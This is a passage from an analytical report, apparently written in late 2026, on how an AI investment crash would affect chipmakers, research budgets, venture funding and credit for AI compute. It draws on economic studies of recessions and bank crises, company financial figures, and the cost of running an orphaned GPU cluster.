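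A compute overhang built up as a result. Backpropagation had existed since the 1980s, but it needed large amounts of data and arithmetic to work well. Meanwhile, video game players were paying for graphics chips that could do many calculations at once. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto used such chips to train AlexNet, a neural network that recognized images. It beat every other entry in a major competition by a wide margin and helped start the current boom. Improvements to the networks and far more training data also contributed to its success.

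### Who pays for better chips in 2026

AI is now the largest source of revenue for the companies that design and make the most advanced chips. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion (93%) came from data centers, according to Observer. A little of the data center revenue came from customers doing work other than AI, such as scientific simulation. Nvidia's other products, including graphics cards for games, brought in about $8 billion.

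TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, depends less on AI. High-performance computing supplied 68% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and smartphones 21%, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. A year earlier, the shares were 57% and 30%, according to Dünya's *TSMC kârda rekor kırdı*. AI supplied at most 68% of revenue in the 2026 quarter, because high-performance computing also includes other demanding computing.

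These percentages imply that revenue from high-performance computing rose from about $19 billion to $32 billion, while smartphone revenue stayed just under $10 billion. Nearly all of TSMC's growth over the year therefore came from the category that includes AI.

TSMC is preparing for much more growth, with about 20 factories under construction compared with the usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Hargreaves Lansdown's *TSMC (Q3 Results)* reports that managers had expected demand for AI chips to grow by more than 50% a year until 2029 and now think that was too low. If AI buyers cut their spending, chipmakers "would feel it quickly", an analyst told AFP, as reported in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026).

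How much this would slow the next chip generations depends on how far spending fell. If TSMC lost half of its high-performance computing revenue, its total revenue would drop by about a third, to $31 billion a quarter. That is slightly less than it earned a year earlier, when it was already preparing its newest manufacturing process. If Nvidia's data-center revenue halved, it would still earn more than it did a year earlier. Both companies could probably keep developing new chips at those levels, although TSMC would have little reason to finish all 20 factories.

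If Nvidia lost 90% of its data-center revenue, its total revenue would fall by more than four fifths, to about $19 billion a quarter. Like the telecom suppliers after 2000, it would have far less money to develop new products. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, so it might have to pay some of those at the same time.

Smartphone sales could not replace the money TSMC would lose in an AI crash. At the current rate, they bring the company about $39 billion a year in revenue. Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) puts TSMC's capital budget for 2026 at $60–64 billion. TSMC's chief executive warned that expensive components were hurting consumer markets. Phone makers would still want better chips, so progress in manufacturing would more likely slow than stop.

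The slowdown would take time to appear. TSMC already sells chips made with its newest process, which supplied 8% of its revenue from wafers, the silicon discs that hold the chips. It has $93.6 billion in cash net of debt, enough to cover about a year and a half of capital spending at this year's rate, so it could finish the chip generations already well under way. Later generations would be at greater risk, because TSMC would have to decide whether to invest in them while some of its factories stood partly empty.

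## Whether research slows in recessions and financial crises

There have been only a few busts in railways, fiber networks, cryptocurrency mining and AI itself. Economists have more evidence on how downturns affect research in general, because they can compare thousands of companies and millions of patents across many downturns. Most of this evidence shows that research slows when money becomes scarce, especially at companies that depend on outside investors or lenders. But it comes mainly from industries that, unlike AI laboratories, spend most of their research money on people.

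### Why a recession might encourage research

When sales are weak, a company loses less by moving people from production to research. Suppose, with invented figures, that a technician produces goods worth $3,000 a week in a boom but only $2,000 in a recession. A week-long experiment that takes up all the technician's time costs $1,000 less in lost production during the recession and is just as likely to succeed. Barlevy (2005), in *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?*, supports this argument with two facts. Researchers produce about as many patents for a given effort in recessions as in booms, and 40% of research wages go to support staff, who could plausibly do other work in the company.

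Yet growth in American companies' research spending or in their number of research scientists and engineers fell in almost every recession year between 1954 and 2002. According to studies listed in *On the Cyclicality of R&D*, research spending also rises and falls with output across the G7 group of large, rich economies.

Trouble borrowing could explain this. Research costs money now and earns it back years later, if at all, so a company whose profits have fallen may need a loan just when lenders have become cautious. *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues, 2012) tested this on 13,000 French firms between 1994 and 2004. Firms that could borrow freely invested more in research in bad times, as the theory predicts, while firms that had trouble borrowing invested less. The difference appeared only in sectors that rely heavily on outside finance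 or own few assets that a lender could seize, such as buildings and machines. At the firms with the most trouble borrowing, research spending fell sharply in recessions and did not rise proportionally in upturns.

In a 2004 working paper, *On the Timing of Innovation in Stochastic Schumpeterian Growth Models*, Barlevy looked for a similar pattern among listed American companies and did not find it. He examined companies with at least $50 million in cash and companies with a net worth of at least $150 million. Their research growth fell in every recession and followed the economy more closely than that of listed companies as a whole. The French study is better evidence on credit, because it compares many individual firms, while Barlevy plots yearly averages over a handful of recessions. Still, his result means that cash does not ensure a company will keep up its research.

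Barlevy's explanation, in *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (2007), is that inventors have to profit quickly because rivals soon build on their inventions. Suppose an invention earns $10 million in a normal year and $4 million in a recession year. If the inventor could profit from it forever, launching it a year early, during a recession, would earn an extra $4 million. But if rivals catch up two years after launch, launching in the recession earns $14 million in total, while launching a year later earns $20 million. Research would have to be more than $6 million cheaper in the recession to be worth doing then.

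This theory predicts bigger cuts where inventions lose their value quickly. Sedgley, Burger and Tan report that Fabrizio and Tsolmon found in 2014 that research followed the economy more closely in industries with faster obsolescence and weaker patent protection. AI resembles those industries, since competitors can overtake a leading model within months and adopt a published method almost at once. Even a laboratory with plenty of cash might therefore cut research if it expected customers to spend little over the next year or two.

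### When lenders cut back

A recession reduces both sales and credit, and either decline could reduce research. To separate the two effects, economists look for lenders that lent less for reasons unrelated to their borrowers.

Commerzbank, a large German bank, lost heavily on international trading in the 2008–09 crisis and then cut its lending in Germany, although its income from German loans had held up. *Disentangling the Effects of a Banking Crisis* (Huber, 2018) compared German counties that depended on the bank to different degrees. Because Commerzbank might have chosen to do business in regions that were already weaker, Huber used the bank's breakup after the Second World War to identify counties that depended on it for historical reasons.

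Innovation and productivity fell in the counties that depended more on Commerzbank, according to Huber's 2017 version of the paper. By 2011 the bank's customers no longer had unusual trouble getting loans, but output and employment stayed low. Companies that had never borrowed from Commerzbank suffered too, because their neighbors bought less and the local business community became weaker. A neocloud's lenders could likewise harm AI companies that never borrowed from them.

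Bank distress in the Great Depression also varied across American counties. In a 2014 study, Nanda and Nicholas found that the distress reduced the number and quality of patents, particularly among companies with research laboratories in capital-intensive industries. The national effect was smaller, because many research companies were in places with healthier banks or in industries that needed less capital. AI is capital-intensive, so the result for those industries is the more worrying one.

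Inventors who worked outside companies lost more. *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2022) uses a century of patents to compare areas before and after the crisis. Their patenting fell sharply in the harder-hit areas and stayed low for a long time. Changes in local retail sales did not predict changes in patenting, which suggests that a lack of funding hurt these inventors more than a lack of customers. Large companies, meanwhile, produced more inventions than before.

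Lending can fall sharply even if most banks survive. Mitchener and Richardson, in *Bank Lending and Deposit Crunches during the Great Depression*, show that surviving banks cut lending when depositors withdrew money in panics. These cuts account for about a third of the fall in American bank lending between 1929 and 1932, more than twice as much as bank failures do.

Hardy and Sever (2020), in *Financial Crises and Innovation*, extended the comparison to many countries and followed patenting for up to ten years after each crisis. They compared industries that rely on outside finance with industries that mostly fund themselves. In the four years after a banking crisis, patenting fell by 9.3% more in the finance-dependent industries, according to a summary by ITIF (2020), an American technology policy institute. This figure understates the total decline in those industries if patenting fell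 in the others too. For example, a 5% fall in the industries that fund themselves would mean a fall of about 14% in the finance-dependent ones.

The losses lasted ten years or longer. Hardy and Sever found no such effect after currency crises, government debt crises or recessions in general. A recession might still reduce research in every industry equally, which their comparison would not detect. They also found that emergency lending to banks seemed to reduce the damage in the short term.

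These results suggest that an AI crash would harm research more if it weakened lenders than if it only made shareholders poorer. But lenders could also stop financing AI while continuing to lend to everyone else. AI companies would then struggle to borrow, almost as if there were a banking crisis, while research in other industries would be safe.

### Start-ups and falling share prices

Start-ups are more exposed to share prices because most of their money comes from investors. Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young private companies, raise money from institutions that also own shares. When share prices fall, these institutions usually commit less to new funds.

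In *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?*, Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020) matched 2.68 million American patents from 1976 to 2017 with records of venture deals. In recessions, the share of patents from venture-backed companies fell by 5.6%, from about 36 in every 1,000 to 34. The decline remained after they allowed for the smaller amount of venture capital invested. Venture-backed patents were also less remarkable in recessions. The table compares how often venture-backed and other patents ranked in the top 1% on three measures.

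| Measure | Normal times | Recessions |
|---|---|---|
| Later patents that cite the patent | 2.5 times as often | 2 times |
| Range of fields the patent draws on | 2.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Citations of academic research | 2 times | 1.6 times |

If the total number of patents stayed the same, venture-backed companies would produce about a quarter fewer highly cited patents, given their 5.6% smaller share and the drop in citations.

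The decline in quality came entirely from early-stage start-ups. In normal times, their patents were three times as likely as others to be among the most cited, but in recessions they were only twice as likely. Investors made 30% fewer early-stage deals in recessions, while the number of late-stage deals barely changed. Early-stage deals fell by 34% in the four months after early March 2020, as the pandemic began.

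Howell and colleagues compared each start-up that already held patents with itself over time and found no drop in inventiveness during recessions. The decline came from investors, who backed less inventive newcomers and put more of their money into companies they already owned. Start-ups that had raised money in the six months before a recession also showed no decline. Deals fell by a similar share in most industries. This is hard to explain by a shortage of customers, since demand for new drugs should fall less than demand for consumer goods.

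A 2015 study by Townsend, cited by Howell and colleagues, found that after the dot-com crash, venture funds with large holdings in information technology were more likely to stop funding their other companies, including biotechnology start-ups. An AI crash could similarly harm research unrelated to AI, because the same funds often invest in several fields.

Chen and Ewens (2025), in *Venture Capital and Startup Agglomeration*, found that a shortage of money for venture capital can hurt start-ups even without a recession. They studied a rule that restricted American banks from investing in venture capital. Where exposure to the rule was one standard deviation higher, funds shrank by 20% and were 10% less likely to raise another fund. Start-ups received less money at lower valuations, and some moved to other states.

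### What booms pay for

A boom may pay for unusual ideas that nobody would fund at other times. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found in *Investment cycles and startup innovation* that start-ups first funded in hot markets were more likely to go bankrupt. But those that went public had higher valuations, more patents and more citations per patent than companies first funded in quieter times. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that in hot markets "new, more radical things get money as well".

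The comparison makes boom-time companies look somewhat better than they are. If more of them fail, the survivors are a more select group and should look better on average. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf think abundant money also makes investors more willing to experiment, and they find the effect strongest among the most experienced investors, who are the least likely to follow the crowd.

Investors may avoid a promising idea because they doubt that others will fund it later. Suppose a start-up needs $5 million to test an idea that has a one-in-ten chance of working. If the test succeeds, another $20 million turns the start-up into a company worth $100 million, a gain of $80 million before subtracting the cost of the test. The average gain is a tenth of that, minus the $5 million, or $3 million. If there is only an even chance that anyone will provide the $20 million, the average gain becomes a loss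 of $1 million. A safer start-up that needs only $5 million in total and will be worth $8 million still offers a $3 million gain.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call this financing risk and argue that extremely novel technologies may need hot markets to survive their early years. Raising all the money upfront would protect the start-up, but investors could no longer limit their losses by ending funding after a failed test.

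Venture capital funds invested around $340 billion in 2025, at least $100 billion more than in any of the three previous years, according to *AI Firms Drove Venture Capital Bounceback in 2025* (Lerner, 2026). A crash would probably prevent many unusual AI start-ups from getting their first investment, but start-ups that had just raised money could keep working through the first part of the bust.

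### Fewer discoveries or worse ones?

A fall in the number of inventions matters less if most of the lost ones were unimportant, which seems partly true of the Great Depression. Babina and colleagues found that independent inventors' lower-quality patents fell the most. *Crisis Innovation*, an earlier version of the work, reports no drop in the total number of later citations these patents received, even though inventors filed fewer of them.

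Hardy and Sever's findings on banking crises are less reassuring. The average quality of patents did not fall after a crisis, but the number of patents did, and so did the quality-adjusted total. If a country files 1,000 patents a year and 50 of them are important, a 10% cut with no change in average quality means five fewer important inventions a year.

Cuts to public funding can eliminate some of the best research. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues studied researchers at 22 universities after large, temporary cuts in federal funding to their narrow fields. The researchers patented more, so patent counts alone would suggest that the cuts had helped, but they published less and founded fewer high-technology companies. The papers they no longer wrote tended to be of higher quality.

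A downturn's effect on the quality of research depends on who loses money. Amateur inventors in 1930 may have dropped their weakest ideas first. Early-stage venture investors and federal agencies fund an unusual amount of original work, so when they cut funding, the quality of research falls as well as the quantity.

The 1930s are also the best-known evidence that a depression need not stop technical progress. In a 2003 article, the economic historian Alexander Field called the years from 1929 to 1941 the most technologically progressive of any comparable period in American history. He based this on productivity, or how much the economy produced from a given amount of labor and capital. His conclusion fits the finding that large companies became more inventive while independent inventors struggled.

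But productivity is a poor measure of current research, because it also rises when companies adopt older inventions or reorganize their factories. American companies in the 1930s could draw on decades of progress in electricity, chemistry and engines. After an AI crash, businesses could similarly spend years learning to use existing models well, and the economy would benefit even if the models improved slowly.

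### Where researchers go

Investment can stop within months, but trained people remain available if they stay in the field. Most of the established core researchers seem to have stayed after both the telecom crash and the second AI winter.

National statistics on the dot-com bust are mixed. Research spending by American industry fell sharply in the 2001 recession, according to Barlevy's working paper, but growth in the number of research scientists and engineers had begun to slow several years earlier, so the bust can't have caused that slowdown. These totals combine all industries, so they could hide large movements out of internet start-ups.

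A boom can set back some workers' careers even before it ends. *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market* (Bai, 2025) studies the effects of changes in local venture funding that plausibly had nothing to do with the workers themselves. More funding led start-ups to hire more people, but the new jobs ended sooner, and the people in them were more likely to leave venture-backed companies within two years. Workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics who joined during booms rose more slowly in seniority over the next two to five years. People in business and management jobs suffered less.

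Bai measures careers, which are only loosely related to discoveries. An engineer who leaves a failed start-up for a university may do better research with a less senior title. But slower advancement could mean that people hired in a boom learn skills that other employers value less, or that their early projects end before they learn much. Either would make a laid-off AI researcher's experience less useful after a crash.

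The Great Depression reduced independent invention more than it reduced the number of inventors. Independent patenting fell more among young and inexperienced inventors, yet inventions by young and inexperienced people at large companies increased the most. Babina and colleagues found that inventors did not immediately leave the worst-hit areas. Some joined companies, where in the long run they produced patents with more influence on later work.

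This worked because some companies still wanted inventors. After an AI crash, the most obvious employers, the hyperscalers and the surviving laboratories, would probably be cutting their own budgets. A company with spare chips could still hire excellent researchers cheaply. Other researchers might join banks, drug companies or universities and keep using AI, but they would have little chance to work on frontier models.

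### How far this applies to AI laboratories

Most industrial research takes place in large companies, so their decisions affect the total more than the fate of start-ups does. Between 1957 and 1998, firms with at least 5,000 employees accounted for 81% of the research that American industry both paid for and carried out, according to Barlevy. If AI laboratories behaved like the rich companies he studied, they would slow their research in a downturn even without running short of money. But his averages over hundreds of firms are a poor guide to what one executive will decide, and a single executive at one of the few leading AI laboratories could change the total substantially.

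Laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic are large companies but still depend on investors, so the evidence on start-ups partly applies to them. Late-stage start-ups did well in past recessions, and Howell and colleagues suggest this is because they are more likely to cover their costs and have support from existing investors. A laboratory that needs more money for each new model has less of this protection. If it needed $34 billion, its investors would have to provide the equivalent of a tenth of all venture capital invested in 2025. It would then face the same financing risk as an early-stage start-up, but with much larger sums.

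Owning chips would protect AI companies' research from tight credit less than owning other tangible assets would. In the French study, tight credit did not make research fall with the economy in sectors with plenty of tangible assets, presumably because firms there could offer collateral. AI companies also borrow against their chips, but a crash would reduce the chips' value just as the companies needed to borrow, so lenders would lend much less against them.

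The size of the declines in these studies is also a poor guide to the effect of an AI crash, because an investment crash could remove far more compute than an ordinary downturn. If an ordinary downturn cut a laboratory's R&D compute by 10%, the formula from the AI Futures Model implies that its progress would be only about 8% slower than at a laboratory whose compute stayed fixed.

Barlevy mentions a theory that research falls in recessions because it relies on purchased goods, so idle workers don't make it cheaper. Economists have mostly rejected this explanation because labor is the main input to research. It fits AI much better, since salaries make up only about a third of the cost of developing models. A laboratory that must buy new chips gets no discount on them in a recession unless chip makers lower their prices.

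A downturn does make research cheaper when a laboratory uses chips it already owns, as it does when the research is done by workers who have little else to do. If the rental price falls from $2.50 to $1.00 an hour, as in the earlier example, a laboratory that uses a million GPU-hours for experiments gives up $1 million in possible rent instead of $2.5 million. To take advantage of this, the laboratory would still have to be able to pay its researchers and its power bills.

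## How AI computing is paid for and how a funding collapse would reach it

The companies that buy AI chips get their money from very different sources, so a funding collapse would reach some of them long before others. In the autumn of 2026, lenders became much more cautious about lending to the weakest buyers, while the strongest kept raising money and planned to spend even more in 2027.

### Who pays for the chips

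The four largest hyperscalers, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, buy most AI computing. Until recently they could pay for it out of profits from advertising, software, online shopping and ordinary cloud services. In the first nine months of 2025, their operations brought in $144.3 billion more than they invested. In the same period of 2026, they invested $496.7 billion and the surplus fell to only $1.3 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish comparison of their accounts. Alphabet and Meta had also stopped buying back their own shares, on which they had spent more than $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

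Companies such as Microsoft and Meta can still draw on savings, borrow and sell shares. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds on 29 October, its first major American bond sale in nine years, and Meta announced plans to sell $95 billion of shares, according to Protos' *AI companies rush to borrow cash as stocks crash* (2026).

Oracle and SpaceX, the rocket company that rents out AI chips, also have other businesses but depend more on lenders. Oracle's debt of $125.3 billion is over three times its cash and securities, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debt Has Exploded 4X To Nearly $500 Billion* (2026).

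Neoclouds have little to offer a lender except chips and customers' contracts. CoreWeave's new loan for Meta's chips, described in Globes' *הימורים על פשיטת רגל*, is typical. Meta has promised to pay to use the chips, and its payments will help repay the loan. If CoreWeave defaults, the lenders can take the chips. CoreWeave has also sold unsecured bonds, whose holders have no claim on particular chips. It needs this debt because it spent $23.6 billion on equipment in the first nine months of 2026, while its operations brought in only $5.6 billion. In the third quarter, its operating profit covered about a quarter of its net interest bill, according to figures in Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026).

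AI labs rent much of their compute and pay for it with money from customers and investors. OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of November, about 20% below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. OpenAI replied that its revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. The company was trying to raise $20 billion from investors, after first seeking at least $30 billion.

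These sums are small next to what the laboratories have promised to spend. Zitron (2026), in *The Rot-Bomb Bubble*, cites a report that OpenAI accounts for more than $718 billion of the future revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have under contract. That is over 14 years of OpenAI's revenue at November's rate. Anthropic's filing for its share sale lists more than $895 billion in commitments, including over $435 billion that it cannot cancel. Zitron, though a harsh critic of the industry, is right that outsiders know little about when most of these payments fall due.

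Chip makers help their customers raise money. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio, where OpenAI plans to lease space for Nvidia hardware. The guarantee takes effect one building at a time, and Nvidia had paid nothing on any of its guarantees by 25 October, Observer reports. Nvidia has also agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity through 2032, according to *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026). Such promises make lenders more willing to lend, but they expose Nvidia to losses if its customers fail.

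A credit crisis confined to weaker borrowers would probably not amount to an investment crash. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German comparison of company plans, puts capital expenditure for 2026 at about $730 billion for the four hyperscalers, $92.5 billion for Oracle, $85.6 billion for SpaceX, $38 billion for CoreWeave and $27 billion for the neocloud Nebius. CoreWeave and Nebius together make up less than 7% of the total, and adding Oracle and SpaceX brings the share to a quarter. If Oracle, SpaceX, CoreWeave and Nebius all halved their spending, the total would fall by about $122 billion. Fitzgerald thinks the hyperscalers will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, about $270 billion more than in 2026, which would more than make up for the loss. The comparison leaves out smaller neoclouds and mixes different fiscal years.

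### How much credit had tightened by December

When investors worry that a borrower won't repay, they pay less for its bonds. CoreWeave's bonds maturing in 2031 pay 9.75% interest. On 1 December they traded at 79 cents for each dollar owed, so a buyer would earn about 16% a year if CoreWeave paid in full. *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*, a German market report that relies on one data provider, compares them with other companies' bonds:

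| Bond | Price (cents per dollar owed) | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, due 2031 | 79.0 | 16.2% |
| Oracle, due 2035 | 78.9 | 8.7% |
| Nvidia, due 2031 | 95.6 | 5.6% |
| Amazon, due 2031 | 95.4 | 5.5% |

A bond's price can fall below 100 cents even if nobody doubts the borrower, because older bonds that pay less interest lose value when interest rates rise. Rates had risen for everyone, and by early October the American government was paying more than 5.3% to borrow for ten years, the most since 2002, according to AFP's *Massive AI borrowing binge rattles US markets, investors* (2026). Oracle's bond costs the same as CoreWeave's, but it pays less interest and matures later, so its yield is much lower. The extra yield over government bonds is a better measure of investors' worry than the price. It was about 11.3 percentage points for CoreWeave and 3.7 for Oracle.

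Investors can also insure against a default. On 25 November, five years of insurance on CoreWeave's debt cost a record 13.14% of the insured sum per year, according to Waters (2026). If lenders recovered 40 cents on the dollar after a default, the insurer would lose 60 cents, so at that price it would break even with a default probability of about 22% a year, or roughly 70% over five years. A model from S&P Global gives 68%. The real probability is probably lower, because insurers also charge for taking the risk. Bettors on Polymarket, a prediction market, put the chance of a CoreWeave bankruptcy by 2029 at 28%.

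Yet investors offered to lend CoreWeave more than $10 billion when it sought $4.3 billion for Meta's chips, according to a follow-up article also titled *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*. The loan's interest rate was set about 3 percentage points above the benchmark, slightly lower than expected. The Daily Upside's *Meta, SpaceX Detail New Financing Plans as Capital Squeeze Hits AI Industry* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose SpaceX competes with neoclouds, had claimed in October that debt markets were almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from other business. CoreWeave's loan suggests that a neocloud can still borrow if its customer is strong enough.

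Total borrowing is harder to interpret. The Financial Times reported on 12 October that new AI-related debt had fallen from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to the investment bank Morgan Stanley. SBS's *'빚투 폭증' 우려에 9월 AI 관련 부채조달액 절반 뚝*, a South Korean summary of that report, attributes the fall partly to doubts about AI's long-term profits. 高's *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来* reports that Morgan Stanley considered the fall temporary. Companies had already borrowed heavily earlier in the year, local opposition and a lack of permits were delaying projects, and rising interest rates meant some deals had to be renegotiated.

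Later events mostly support Morgan Stanley. Besides Microsoft's bond sale, Oracle filed in early November to raise $20 billion in debt and shares. Minevich reports that Morgan Stanley forecast in November nearly $570 billion in AI-related debt for the whole year. Companies had borrowed $466 billion by the end of September, so the forecast implies about $35 billion a month for the rest of 2026. That is more than in September but well below the average of $52 billion a month over the first nine months.

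Nvidia became more cautious as well. It reduced its commitments to neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion, and they now take effect only after a neocloud has secured financing and its equipment is running. That makes them less useful to a neocloud whose lenders want Nvidia's support before they lend. Nvidia had also planned with several large investment firms to provide more than $500 billion for AI projects, but by 13 November the plan had produced no loans, according to a New York Times report cited by Waters. Lenders complained that Nvidia's offer to cover 25% of a deal left them too exposed.

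None of this had yet reduced total spending. The four hyperscalers invested 83% more in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to a Financial Times report cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for its next quarter, about 12% more than in its record third quarter.

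Nvidia's record sales are less reassuring because the company began giving its stronger customers between 90 days and a year to pay. Waters reports that Nvidia would have been owed about $16 billion less if customers had paid as promptly as in January. Bond prices reflect what investors expect over the next several years, but chip sales reflect orders from months earlier, so sales can be at a record even if a decline is coming.

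### From a lender to a research team

A credit shortage would first affect new orders. Waters cites a guest on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast who said that lenders were lending 80% of the value of chips in the summer but now wanted to lend only 50 to 60%. At 80%, a neocloud with $1 billion of its own money could borrow $4 billion and buy $5 billion of chips. At 60% it can buy only $2.5 billion, and at 50% only $2 billion. Its orders fall by half or more even if the interest rate stays the same.

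Higher interest rates matter less for chips than for buildings, which are paid off over a longer period. On a five-year loan repaid in equal installments, raising the rate from 9% to 16% increases each payment by about 19%. On a 20-year loan, the same rise increases each payment by 54%. Expensive credit would therefore discourage new data centers more than new chips, and some of the effect would appear only when companies ran out of places to put their machines.

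The next decision is whether to lease those buildings. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times report that CoreWeave's leases on its buildings run for at least 15 years, while its contracts with customers end sooner. A neocloud that doubts it can find later customers has good reason to stop signing leases. Without those leases, the developer may be unable to borrow for construction.

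Some laboratories already depend on developers in this position. SB Energy, the developer of the Ohio campus, needs $174 billion to fulfill contracts worth $430 billion, mostly with OpenAI. It has not completed a data center, and its plan to go public is on hold. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August and plans for nearly 500,000. Anthropic can abandon its $45 billion deal with Nscale if a major project in West Virginia is late. If such projects fail, the laboratories lose compute they expected later but keep what they use today.

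Neoclouds can replace some of the missing credit by asking customers to pay early. CoreWeave expects about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over three months, according to ABC Money's *CoreWeave bond purchase* (2026). Nebius is counting on prepayments for as much as 85% of the $40–45 billion it plans to spend in 2027. This moves the shortage to the customers. A laboratory that rents a cluster for four years at $1 billion a year needs $1 billion in the first year if it pays as it goes. If it has to pay half of the total in advance and the rest in equal yearly payments, it needs $2.5 billion in the first year.

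The laboratory's existing contracts also expire. If it cannot raise enough money, it has to let some lapse, although lower rents after a crash would allow it to renew more. A lapse doesn't always mean that a laboratory is short of money, since it may prefer newer chips. Anthropic, for example, decided not to keep renting 50,000 older chips from SpaceX.

Research could then lose a far larger share of its compute than the laboratory as a whole. Suppose a laboratory rents 100,000 chips, uses half for its customers and half for research, and cannot afford to renew contracts for 30,000. If it protects the service that brings in revenue, its total compute falls by 30%, but its research compute falls by 60%, from 50,000 chips to 20,000. Progress would then be about half as fast as at a laboratory that kept all its research chips, according to the formula from the AI Futures Model.

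Google's researchers are in a different position because Alphabet owns chips and has other income. Their access to computing power depends mainly on how Alphabet divides its chips among research, its own products and cloud customers. Tight credit would affect them only if it changed that division or led Alphabet to order fewer chips.

### Why the shortage would arrive late

Chips and buildings take time to deliver, so a cut in orders would not reduce compute immediately. Epoch AI has estimated how long each kind of expansion takes. The table applies those lead times to a cut made in December 2026.

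| What companies stop doing | Usual lead time | When the lost capacity would have arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Almost none | At once |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | About 6 months | Mid-2027 |
| Building a data center | 1–2 years | Late 2027 to late 2028 |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years | Late 2028 |
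| Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years | Late 2030 to late 2031 |

Companies can sometimes build much faster than these typical figures. The first phase of xAI's Colossus data center took 122 days. Long lead times slow the growth of compute while funding is plentiful, but they also mean that many projects are already under way when funding stops.

Contracts could keep those projects going. At the end of September, Alphabet had purchase commitments of $924 billion, most of them for technical infrastructure. Of that, $213.4 billion falls due within 12 months, slightly more than all its capital expenditure for 2026. Alphabet would find it hard to stop buying quickly, though not every commitment is for chips or buildings. Zitron cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the largest AI companies together have about $1 trillion in leases that have not yet started and about $2 trillion in guarantees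 and take-or-pay contracts, which require a customer to pay even if it doesn't use what it ordered.

Oracle expects its capital expenditure to peak in its current and next fiscal years, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). By then it plans to have added 7 gigawatts of data-center capacity, bringing its total to more than 10 gigawatts, roughly three times what it has now.

Growth would therefore fade gradually. Suppose the industry has 100 chips, with another 60 on order for 2027 and 20 for 2028, and then stops ordering. Its compute grows by 60% in 2027, 12.5% in 2028 and not at all in 2029. The 2027 figure alone could make the crash seem to have done little harm. This pattern and Epoch AI's lead times for data centers both fit Todd's estimate of a couple of years.

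A commitment brings new chips only if somebody can pay for them. The neocloud Lambda's largest agreement with Nvidia, worth about $34.9 billion, now allows either side to withdraw. If either did, Nvidia could sell the chips to someone else, so the industry's total compute might still grow even if Lambda's did not. A laboratory that rents its chips is also more exposed than the industry as a whole, because it could lose compute as soon as it missed its payments.

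### Why late 2026 is a poor test

Tight credit would be an unlikely cause of any noticeable slowdown in AI progress in the months after October, because the hyperscalers were still increasing their spending and chips ordered in the spring were still arriving. For the same reasons, the lack of a slowdown would be weak evidence that AI can do without new investment.

Some laboratories also paused training and held back models in 2026 because of safety concerns. A pause can slow progress even when a laboratory has plenty of money and chips. The laboratory still has its machines, though, and can use them for other work or restart training within days, whereas after a funding cut it may no longer have them. Both can delay new models, so release dates can't be used to tell a pause from a funding cut. Figures for R&D compute could help, if laboratories published them.

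Safety decisions can also cause financial trouble. A laboratory that holds back a model earns nothing from it, and investors may then offer less money. The Journal's sources attributed much of OpenAI's missed revenue target to the slow start of a model it did release, GPT-6.2, so caution alone does not explain the shortfall. Investors might also lend less because they expect laboratories or governments to slow development deliberately. Fitzgerald's forecast of $1 trillion in spending for 2027 assumes no serious "pacing" of the AI market.

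Other problems in the autumn had little to do with whether AI was profitable. At least 47 large data-center projects had been delayed, withdrawn or blocked during 2026, according to figures cited by Parekh, and more than 1,000 American communities had tried to restrict AI infrastructure. A well-funded company can still fail to get a building permit or a grid connection. Nvidia's shares also fell amid an investigation into chip smuggling and the resignation of its chief executive, so doubts about demand for compute were not the only reason AI share prices fell.

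## What an orphaned AI cluster costs to run and how long it stays useful

When a neocloud goes bankrupt, whoever takes over its chips has to decide whether to keep them running. The earlier example assumed running a chip costs $0.50 an hour. Published prices give a similar figure per chip for a cluster of 10,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023.

### Buying and running 10,000 H100s

H100s usually come in servers of eight, so the cluster has 1,250 servers. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the price of a server at about $190,000, or $250,000 with its share of the network and storage. At $250,000 per server, the cluster costs $312.5 million, or $31,250 per chip. Spread over five years of constant use, that comes to 71 cents per GPU-hour, compared with 59 cents over six years and $1.19 over three.

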